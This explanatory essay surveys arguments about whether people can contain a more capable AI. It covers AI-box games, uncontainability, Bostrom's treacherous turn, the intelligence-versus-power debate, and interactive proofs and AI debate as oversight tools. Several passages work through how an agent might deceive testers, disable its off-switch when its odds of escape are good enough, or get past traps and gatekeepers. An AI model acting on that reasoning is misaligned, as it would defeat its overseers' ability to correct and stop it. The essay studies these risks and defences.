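Low stakes may matter more. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and releases nothing, so their decision is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought the world was at risk. Yudkowsky's results fit this objection. He won both games played for $20 or less and one of the three played for much more. The gatekeeper who lost that higher-stakes game later wrote that they had tried not to care about the money because they wanted to see how he did it. In the discussion of Datawitch's game, two readers offered to stake at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get past them. But Yudkowsky's five games, played against different people, are too few to show that the money made the difference.

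Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret so that people couldn't read one and say that they would have done better. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in too easily, or let the AI out to draw attention to AI safety. The exceptions are two of Tuxedage's games, where other people read the records and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

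Another objection, from *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, is that prison guards rarely choose to free their prisoners, even those more intelligent than they are, and that Yudkowsky probably could not talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. Unlike the gatekeeper in the game, however, a guard has colleagues, usually has no authority to release anyone, and would face punishment for doing it. So the game tests one person's resolve without an institution to support it. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try them.

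Defenders of the games reply that the AI needs only a small chance of success in each conversation. If a gatekeeper gives in once in a hundred conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in a hundred is 63%. Extra locks don't help if the gatekeeper can be talked into opening them too. But the overseer controls how many conversations take place and how many people must agree to a release. If three gatekeepers had to agree, each with an independent 1% chance of giving in, the AI would be released once in a million attempts. The real chance would probably be higher, because an argument that persuades one gatekeeper may well persuade the others.

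Neither player in these games was a superintelligence, so the games can't measure how a person would do against one. But they are evidence against the belief that a determined person can always say no, because several people who held it let the AI out. Yudkowsky's explanation is that even when people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, somebody else may find one.

### Why the overseer cannot list every move

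On Arbital, a website for explaining AI alignment, Yudkowsky and others extended the same reasoning to strategies of every kind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* starts with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If a novice could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, the novice could make those moves and play at least as well. The novice can't play that well, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. This is called Vingean unpredictability, after Vinge.

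This step is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. The novice might predict most of Deep Blue's moves, including every forced recapture, and get only the few that decide the game wrong. They can also be confident that Deep Blue will win, even if they don't know how it will do so. An agent can also be unpredictable without being clever. Arbital grants that an agent less competent than a human can still surprise us by searching among options that people rarely consider.

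The domain of a contest is rich, relative to some observer, if it has too many irregular options for the observer to search through and its known rules don't let the observer rule out the outcomes they are worried about. Tic-tac-toe on paper is at the opposite extreme, but a game between two people in a room is much richer, because the players can do things that aren't moves in the game.

An experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002 showed that electronic circuits can work in more ways than they appear to. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps the ones that score best, to look for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One circuit scored well by acting as a radio and picking up a signal from nearby computers. The algorithm had no understanding of radio and was in no sense smarter than the experimenters, but it found this option because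 nothing had ruled it out.

If a blind search can do this, an agent that knows more than its overseer can presumably do it more often and on purpose. Some of its plans may depend on facts the overseer doesn't have, just as people a thousand years ago would not have recognised an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. Arbital calls such an agent strongly uncontainable. The overseer could look at one of these plans, not realise that it would work, and approve it.

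So an overseer who has blocked every route they can think of should not conclude that they have blocked every route. That doesn't mean another route exists. One working version of the claim gives only a probability, at least one in three, that a superintelligence with more than the narrowest options is uncontainable. That risk would be unacceptable in a bridge, but it is far from a proof that containment must fail.

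### Efficiency, and why traps may fail

An overseer who can't list all of an agent's good moves may still hope to exploit a bad one. Arbital uses the idea of efficiency to argue against relying on this. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, in some domain, if the observer can neither identify a predictable error in its estimates nor name an action that would serve its goals better than the one it will choose. The agent's estimates can still be wrong, but the observer can't tell in which direction.

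Share prices are the standard example. A company's shares may well fall by a tenth next month, but an ordinary investor who could reliably predict such falls could make a fortune. Most people can't, so the price is efficient relative to them. Likewise, when a club player thinks a strong chess program has blundered, the player has most likely missed something.

A simple trap won't work on an efficient agent. Suppose an overseer leaves a door unlocked, expecting the agent to walk through it and set off an alarm. If the overseer can see that walking through is a bad move for the agent, an efficient agent will avoid it. Any plan that relies on the agent making a mistake the overseer can recognize has the same problem.

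But efficiency depends on what the observer knows. Somebody who has heard about tomorrow's merger can predict the share price, even if no ordinary investor can. An overseer who set a trap has similar inside information. If ten files look the same and the overseer has secretly put an alarm on one, the agent can't work out which to avoid just by looking at them, however intelligent it is. It may find out some other way, for example by reading the overseer's email. It may also suspect a trap and leave all ten alone, which is fine if the overseer only wanted to protect the files. Efficiency is also an assumption about a particular agent in a particular domain, and somebody has to check it each time. People who can't find mistakes in a program's chess may still be able to find them in its judgement of people.

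### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that testing an agent before trusting it, to avoid being fooled, could fail against the agents that most need testing. Suppose developers keep an AI in a closed environment and plan to release it if it behaves well. If the AI understands its situation and has goals that conflict with theirs, it will see that it can achieve more by behaving well until it is too strong for them to stop. It then stops cooperating without warning, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

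Suppose an overseer thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and a safe agent passes every test. If a treacherous agent gives itself away in 30% of tests, ten passes in a row raise the overseer's confidence that the agent is safe from 50% to 97%. If it gives itself away in only 1% of tests, ten passes raise that confidence to about 53%. If it never gives itself away, the overseer's confidence stays at 50%. A more intelligent agent presumably makes fewer slips, so passing becomes weaker evidence of safety as the danger grows.

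A good record with earlier systems can also mislead. Bostrom imagined a scenario in which early AI systems cause accidents, for example in driverless cars, that become rarer as the systems become smarter. People would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer. But the systems behind this trend would be too weak to gain anything by deception, and the trend could continue until the first system strong enough to gain from it.

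A treacherous turn doesn't require a plan to deceive. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its developers smile. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be helpful. Once it is strong enough, it can get more smiles by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. An overseer who checked the system for lies would find none, because it was never pretending.

The deliberate version requires an agent that wants something its overseers don't, understands that they are testing it, and hides this from the time it first can. The agent also has to judge correctly when it is strong enough. Overseers can make that judgement harder by staging opportunities to escape. If nine of every ten apparent opportunities are fake and the agent can't tell which, it has a 90% chance of getting caught if it takes the first one. An agent that waits until it is certain may never act, and will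 keep doing what its overseers want in the meantime. This only works if the fakes are convincing, which is harder to achieve with a more perceptive agent.

### Surprised but not beaten

A player can beat an opponent whose moves they can't predict. In counting-to-21, a child who has said 11 doesn't need to know whether the opponent will add 1, 2, 3 or 4, because there is a winning answer to each. Similarly, anyone who has learned how to checkmate a lone king with a king and queen can do it against Deep Blue, usually without predicting any of its moves. Deep Blue's superior skill would have helped it avoid that position, but it no longer helps once Deep Blue is there.

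Arbital makes an exception for tic-tac-toe, but only while the agent is confined to the game. An agent that could turn its circuits into a radio and get onto the internet might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face.

An overseer therefore needs a limit on outcomes that holds whichever plan the agent chooses. Such limits exist outside games too. If somebody enciphers a message with a truly random key as long as the message, and never uses the key again, an eavesdropper who sees only the enciphered text learns nothing about the message except its length. This is a theorem, and it holds however clever the eavesdropper is. But the eavesdropper could still steal the key or bribe the person who wrote the message. The argument from rich domains is strongest here, because the theorem doesn't cover such attacks.

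A rich domain also contains things the agent doesn't know about. Arbital's point that a less competent agent can be unpredictable applies to overseers too, who may have cameras, colleagues or habits that a smarter agent has had no chance to learn about. How much this helps depends on whether each side can recover from a mistake, since an agent that gets caught may never have another chance and an overseer may not be able to undo a release they failed to stop.

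## 2014 to 2026: the reply that intelligence is not the same as power

Some people who replied to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* accepted that machines might become far more intelligent than humans but denied that this would put the machines in charge. They argued that a very clever agent might be unable to make people do what it wants, or might not want to rule them.

### Cats, emus and elephants

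The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known examples in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his website, Idle Words. He imagined Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could learn everything about feline behaviour, but he couldn't make an unwilling cat go in. An AI on a server would also lack a body at first, so it would have to get its way by talking. Albert Einstein could have grabbed his cat, but he would have been relying on strength, and the cat might still have won. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army, which sent soldiers with machine guns against the country's emus in the 1930s but lost when the birds scattered.

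The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI could use an internet connection to act in the world without a body. Programs already trade shares, and an AI could send email, rent computers, copy its own code or hire someone to put a cat in a carrier. People, unlike cats, also act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone who can only type can still persuade, hire or blackmail them.

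The cat is safe from Hawking's arguments because it can't understand them, just as the threat of mutual destruction in Schelling's example doesn't work on someone who doesn't understand it. An overseer who reads an agent's messages gives up that protection. The overseer could regain it by not reading the messages, but would then lose most of the benefit of having the agent.

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes seemed safe because they fly fast and lay thousands of eggs, but researchers have found a gene that makes a male have only sons, who inherit the gene and also have only sons. Releasing enough of these males could wipe out a species. A less intelligent side can therefore win for a long time and then lose to a method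 it could never have foreseen. There are still plenty of rats, though MIRI thinks this is partly because people worry about the side effects of killing them all.

The cat and the emus are also weak models for an overseer because they only escaped control. The cat stayed out of the carrier and the emus stayed alive, but neither had any control over what Hawking or the army did next. An overseer has to direct or stop the smarter party, which is harder than dodging it.

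Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned whether power grows with intelligence at all. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

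MIRI answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, since humans have one over chimpanzees despite many human limits. It also expects a much bigger gap between AI and humans than between elephants and mice, because computer hardware could give an AI the same millionfold speed as Vinge's prisoner. Davis had said that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same things if people are willing to wait. MIRI sees saving time as the danger, because AI scientists at that speed could race ahead of human ones. But MIRI concedes that thinking is only part of science. If a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the AI would have to wait for somebody to build it, and people could monitor its progress more easily.

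The comparison with chimpanzees also partly supports Davis. Humans had roughly their present brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they dominated the planet, and what changed was mostly their knowledge and tools. A new intelligence that lacked both might therefore achieve little for a long time, but an AI could start with everything people have written down.

To keep the advantage, Davis proposed that the builders hide a device inside the machine that cuts the power, or sets off a small grenade, when it receives a signal. Because they build the machine, they can put the device where the machine can't reach it or learn how it works. This makes good use of secrecy and of moving first, but Wiener's objection still applies, because somebody has to know when to send the signal. The grenade is also useless if the AI has already copied itself to another computer. Davis also proposed that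 power grids and nuclear weapons run on conventional programs that people understand very well, a precaution that doesn't depend on timing.

### Being clever and wanting power

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of a takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans like to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. Nobody has to build those drives into a machine. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued the same. Cegłowski gave the example of a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around all day playing World of Warcraft.

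This argument is only about whether an agent would try to get past its overseers. It gives no reason to expect the overseers to win if the agent did try.

The usual answer is that an agent can seek control without wanting it for its own sake. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Money and computing power are also useful for most goals. MIRI compares such an agent to a company whose only aim is to maximise its value, a simple aim that leads to a lot of complicated planning. In the case Christiano described in Toronto, the agent did not need to want power to break into a software maintainer's email. Access was presumably just useful for getting its code accepted.

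The strength of this reason depends on the agent's chances. Suppose an agent has a task to finish, and there is a 10% chance that its overseer will switch it off first. If it cooperates, it has a 90% chance of finishing. Disabling the switch would guarantee that it finishes, but if it were caught trying, it would be shut down immediately. Trying then makes sense only if the agent has a better than 90% chance of getting away with it. An agent with an open-ended goal might be able to achieve only a fifth as much under supervision as it could in control, in which case any chance above 20% would be worth taking. An agent therefore has less reason to try if its overseer is hard to fool or sets it modest tasks.

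MIRI agrees that limited goals would help, and thinks they may be possible, since humans such as Cegłowski's roommate aren't maximisers. But it worries that nobody will build systems that way by default, because companies earn more from an AI that does more, and because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness".

Pinker also considers the danger of an AI taking an instruction too literally, for example by flooding a town because its goal was to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He thinks such stories are self-refuting, because people would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet still misunderstand what people meant. Bostrom's treacherous turn answers the point about testing, because an agent that understands its situation could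 pass the tests.

The second part of Pinker's argument conflicts with his own principle that being smart is different from wanting something. If he is right about that, an AI could fully understand what people meant and still not want to do it. Davis made a similar argument to Pinker's, that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality and could then simply follow it. MIRI replied that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

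### What nobody can predict

An agent that plans to trick people months ahead needs some idea of what they will do, and intelligence can't always supply one. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example, and detailed forecasts of it become useless after about ten days. If errors double every T days, measurements that are k times more accurate extend the forecast by

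extra days = T × log₂ k

Suppose forecast errors double every two days. An agent with instruments a thousand times better than everyone else's starts with a thousandth of the error. But ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 20 days the agent's forecast is about as bad as everyone else's was at the start. Instruments a million times better would extend that lead to only about 40 days. A more intelligent agent could build better instruments and use them better, but each further 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

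People may be unpredictable in the same way. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of a whole brain. If it is largely true, even a superintelligence could not predict what a particular official will decide next month.

Another limit is missing information. Pinker points out that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by testing its ideas, and that events happen at their own pace however fast it thinks. In his slides on AI as a normal technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three kinds of limits on human ability: too little computation in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and a lack of knowledge in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, so more computation would help an AI much less with them.

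Machines can get around part of this limit by pooling experience. MIRI imagines a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That comes to 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. But it still couldn't find out within a year what effects a drug has on people after ten years.

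Another reply is that an agent can steer what it can't predict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, treat prediction and steering as separate parts of intelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A driver can't forecast the next gust of wind but keeps the car in its lane by correcting after each one. A farmer who can't predict the rain can build a reservoir. A swindler who sends a million emails doesn't know which recipients will fall for them, but only needs to know that some will.

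In a chaotic system, small errors grow as fast as small pushes, so an agent that gave the weather a tiny push today couldn't tell whether it would cause or prevent a storm in 20 days unless it had measured the atmosphere at least as finely as it pushed. More often, an agent trying to steer such a system would have to keep watching and correcting, and an overseer can interrupt that by cutting the connection. Other people also make corrections, and they can undo the agent's work without understanding its plan, just as a thermostat can undo the effect of a clever person opening a window.

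So the limits on prediction protect an overseer more from long plots than from short ones. An agent talking to a gatekeeper sees each reply before choosing its next message, so it hardly needs to forecast. In a longer contest, the overseer can make itself even harder to predict by deciding some things at random, as the coin-tosser does in matching pennies.

### Authority, institutions and shared tools

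The most powerful people in the world are not its best physicists. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He rejects defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, because that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's version of this definition can avoid that result, because nobody would obey Stalin in most of the environments it covers.

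Patel worries more about groups of AIs than about a single scheming AI. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a Britain with many people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world. A reader replied that a thousand nearly identical copies of one AI could act as a group from the start. MIRI had given Cegłowski much the same answer when he argued that a genius working alone can't do much. It compared a server farm to villages of Einsteins who each pass on new skills to all the others. Neither reply shows that the copies would want the same things, but an overseer couldn't count on them to disagree.

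Pinker adds that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and power supply. That is true only as long as the people know what they are cooperating with, and someone who takes a paid job over the internet may never find out who the client is.

The sceptics' other hope is that people will have powerful AI too. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that an AI with long-term plans of its own would have no overwhelming advantage over people who use AI tools for shorter tasks. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace in 2024, sets out the argument that AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand over more and more of them, as they may soon do with driving. They could lose control that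 way without being outwitted. The same piece gives the counterargument that owning far superior software doesn't generally disempower people, even when it makes many decisions for them.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI, and they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. In the future they describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They also predict that AI will do no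 better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

On this view, the capability gap that matters is the one between the agent and an overseer with AI tools, and that gap could be small or even zero. This is a strong point if the tools are honest. But the overseer gains nothing from an assistant that is a copy of the agent and shares its goals. An overseer who can't tell whether the assistant is honest faces the original problem again, this time with the assistant.

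By November 2026, the two had founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow this down. They think many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's harshest critics take only the first seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from change take only the second seriously. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress will. Making models pursue the right goals is only one of the defences they favour, and they call society's resilience the most neglected.

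One of their examples is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation. Regulation wouldn't slow down an agent that ignored it, though. Physical bottlenecks are more reliable, because a chip factory takes a long time to build whether or not its owner has a permit.

Kapoor and his colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers by leading AI agents. If this gap persists, it should help overseers more against slow deception than against hacking. An agent can practise breaking into a server because it knows at once whether it has succeeded, but it has far less to learn from when it tries to win an institution's trust over several years.

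Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes the opposite position. Both also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that makes the same case. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such an AI could acquire the resources that sceptics count on, so the defenders' greater wealth and numbers would protect them only at the start. The essay also warns that AI may spend very little time near the human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

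Go is a favourable example for this argument, because a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, and nobody can practise taking over a country that way. But if AI improved at other tasks even a tenth as fast, courts, regulators and companies would have about ten years to learn from systems near human level, and they often take longer than that to change.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) describes the belief in imminent superintelligence as a set of claims about where AI is heading, each combined with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Kapoor and his colleagues accept many of the claims about direction, including that AI could come to automate AI research, a possibility they want to test. Institutions are a much better defence if they have decades to adapt. Shared tools depend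 on timing too, since a defender who gets a new model a year after an attacker does may get it too late.

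## 2018 to 2026: how a weak judge can check a stronger reasoner

People who use AI tools to watch a more capable agent need a way to tell whether the tools are honest. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. They imagine a verifier with modest computing power that must check whether a statement is true, and a prover with unlimited computing power that may be lying. In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover and catches false claims with high probability, however clever the prover is.

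### A professor, two graphs and a coin

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if relabelling the points turns one into the other. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 25* describes a professor who asks some brilliant students, whom he doesn't trust, whether two graphs are the same. If they are, the students can show him the relabelling and he can check it line by line. Convincing him that they are different is harder, because the students would have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 quintillion. Nobody knows of a way to write a short proof for every pair of different graphs.

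Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the professor can use a coin instead. He secretly tosses it to pick one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random, and asks the students which graph he started with. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but the students can see whether the lines form one loop or two, so they always answer correctly.

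Now suppose both graphs are hexagons that differ only in their labels, and the students falsely claim that the graphs have different structures. A randomly relabelled hexagon is equally likely to have come from either one, so even an all-powerful liar can only guess which one the professor picked. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The professor doesn't need to know how the students tell large graphs apart, and he may be unable to do it himself. But the procedure protects him only from accepting a false claim. If the students answer wrongly, the graphs may still be different, and the students may just not be clever enough to tell.

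The coin flip also has to stay secret, like a player's choice in matching pennies. If the students could see it, they could always name the right graph and convince the professor that any two graphs were different.

### What Shamir's theorem adds

Experts at first expected interactive proofs to do only slightly more than written ones. *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) describes how this changed within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by email that he could check the answers to a very hard counting problem by questioning several provers. By 13 December, other researchers needed only one prover. On 26 December, Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE.

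IP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle in modest time by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with modest memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. "Modest" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One problem in PSPACE is working out who can force a win in Go, on a board of any size, when the number of turns is limited. As far as anyone knows, the verifier could not do this alone in modest time, but Shamir's theorem means they can check a prover's answer.

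Shamir's method turns a logical statement into a long arithmetic expression, and the prover has to defend a claim about its value. In an example Mittmann works through, the value is 2. The verifier can't calculate the value directly, but knows it equals the height of a certain curve at 0 multiplied by its height at 1. The curve is z² + 1, so the heights are 1 and 2.

Suppose a lying prover claims that the value is 3. It has to send the verifier a false curve whose heights at z = 0 and z = 1 multiply to 3, such as 2z + 1, which has heights of 1 and 3. The verifier checks the multiplication, then picks a random z and asks the prover to defend the curve's height there. The true and false curves meet only at z = 0 and z = 2, so if the verifier picks from about a million numbers, the prover has about a 2 in a million chance of getting away with the lie. Otherwise, it has to defend another false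 number for a shorter expression. After enough rounds, the expression is so short that the verifier can calculate it without help.

Unlike the professor, this verifier doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Shamir's conference paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), uses only coin flips that both sides can see. The timing matters instead, because the prover has to commit to a curve before it learns where the verifier will test it. As Goldreich and colleagues note, interactive proofs without randomness can do no more than written ones. The prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation.

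The weak verifier wins because the prover can't predict its random choices, the claim is precise enough to break into smaller claims, and the verifier can check each answer. The theorem also assumes that the prover can only answer questions, so it gives no protection against bribery or theft.

This is useful even when the prover's power is limited. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum describe a client who pays an untrusted server to run a calculation. The client can check the result without repeating the calculation, in little more time than it takes to read the input.

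### Debate

Much of what an overseer wants to know can't be written down as a formula. Whether a contract is fair, for example, depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is no longer true when the calculation has to consult a "black box" such as a person. Shamir's method needs the value of the expression when z is 3, but a person can't supply it, because they can only be asked about sentences that are true (1) or false (0).

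A method called debate can get around this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two strong AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. In their example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only a tiny part of what could be said about holidays, the part that two experts thought would decide the matter.

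Debate gives each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, because only one can win. This can still work when an overseer's AI assistant is a copy of the agent it is watching, since even two copies will attack each other's arguments if both want to win. But it won't help if they care more about something else, such as fooling the judge together.

Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They show how this can be true in mathematics. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. If her two answers add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge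 has done some addition and one easy test instead of a million.

In theory, a judge who hears a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. In a debate, though, the judge only has to decide the last small point in dispute, which could be about what a sentence means.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to commit to a false digit at the start. When it could change its answer, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could fake a pixel, but an AI system arguing about the real world may be able to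 invent evidence.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the argument about primes, Bob always knows which half is wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from knowing which part of an argument was wrong. They illustrate the trick in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime but which nobody had managed to factor. A liar claiming it is prime picks a suitable number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could also factor the number.

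In the physics debates, liars supported a false answer with many smaller claims that each sounded plausible. The honest debater knew there was a mistake but couldn't find it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

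Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to search, or if it holds up despite a few mistakes. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. For example, an expert with long experience may be right to feel 90% sure of something but unable to explain it to a layperson step by step.

Doubly-efficient debate is a partial answer. Earlier theories assumed that the honest debater could carry out impossibly long calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest system can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 10,000 sentences. One debater writes out all the reasoning behind it, and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. A person then judges only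 that step, so a longer contract doesn't require more human judgements.

Doubly-efficient debate only works if the reasoning consists of steps that people could have checked themselves, given enough time. An AI system that reaches its conclusions by something like an expert's intuition may have no such steps to write down. The method therefore makes good use of the arguments that Barnes and Christiano trusted, but doesn't extend debate to the ones they worried about.

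The same researchers tackled the hidden mistake more directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The first debater still splits its claim into smaller ones, but the second now only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. If a dishonest first debater has hidden one false claim among 100, and neither side can find it, the second debater can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The first debater could respond by showing that one of the estimates is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

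This can be unfair to an honest debater. Even if all 100 of its claims are true, an opponent can give each a 99% chance of being true, an error too small to expose easily. The researchers' guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates shift slightly. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right isn't stable, so the honest debater would have to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and sometimes there may not be one.

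### What happened when people and models judged debates

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker AI judges scored 76% and 48%. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. But debate was reliably better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Passing on hidden facts is easier than explaining something the judge isn't clever enough to work out, so these results don't show that debate lets a judge check a smarter debater.

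Carro, Mester and colleagues removed this advantage in an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, and about half in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows results for people and for AI judges that had not been told what to believe. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

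| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

The result for people is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Because people began below 50%, they would have improved even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Their final score of 57.6% is above the 50% expected from guessing, but with 92 people that difference could easily be luck, and so could the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. The strongest results came from combining several people's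 answers and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The paper's title understates how well the AI judges did. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and every model in the table except Gemma finished far ahead of the people. Carro and colleagues think debate had little room to help because the models had already learned many of the answers in training. When the researchers instructed the models to start from a true or false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's.

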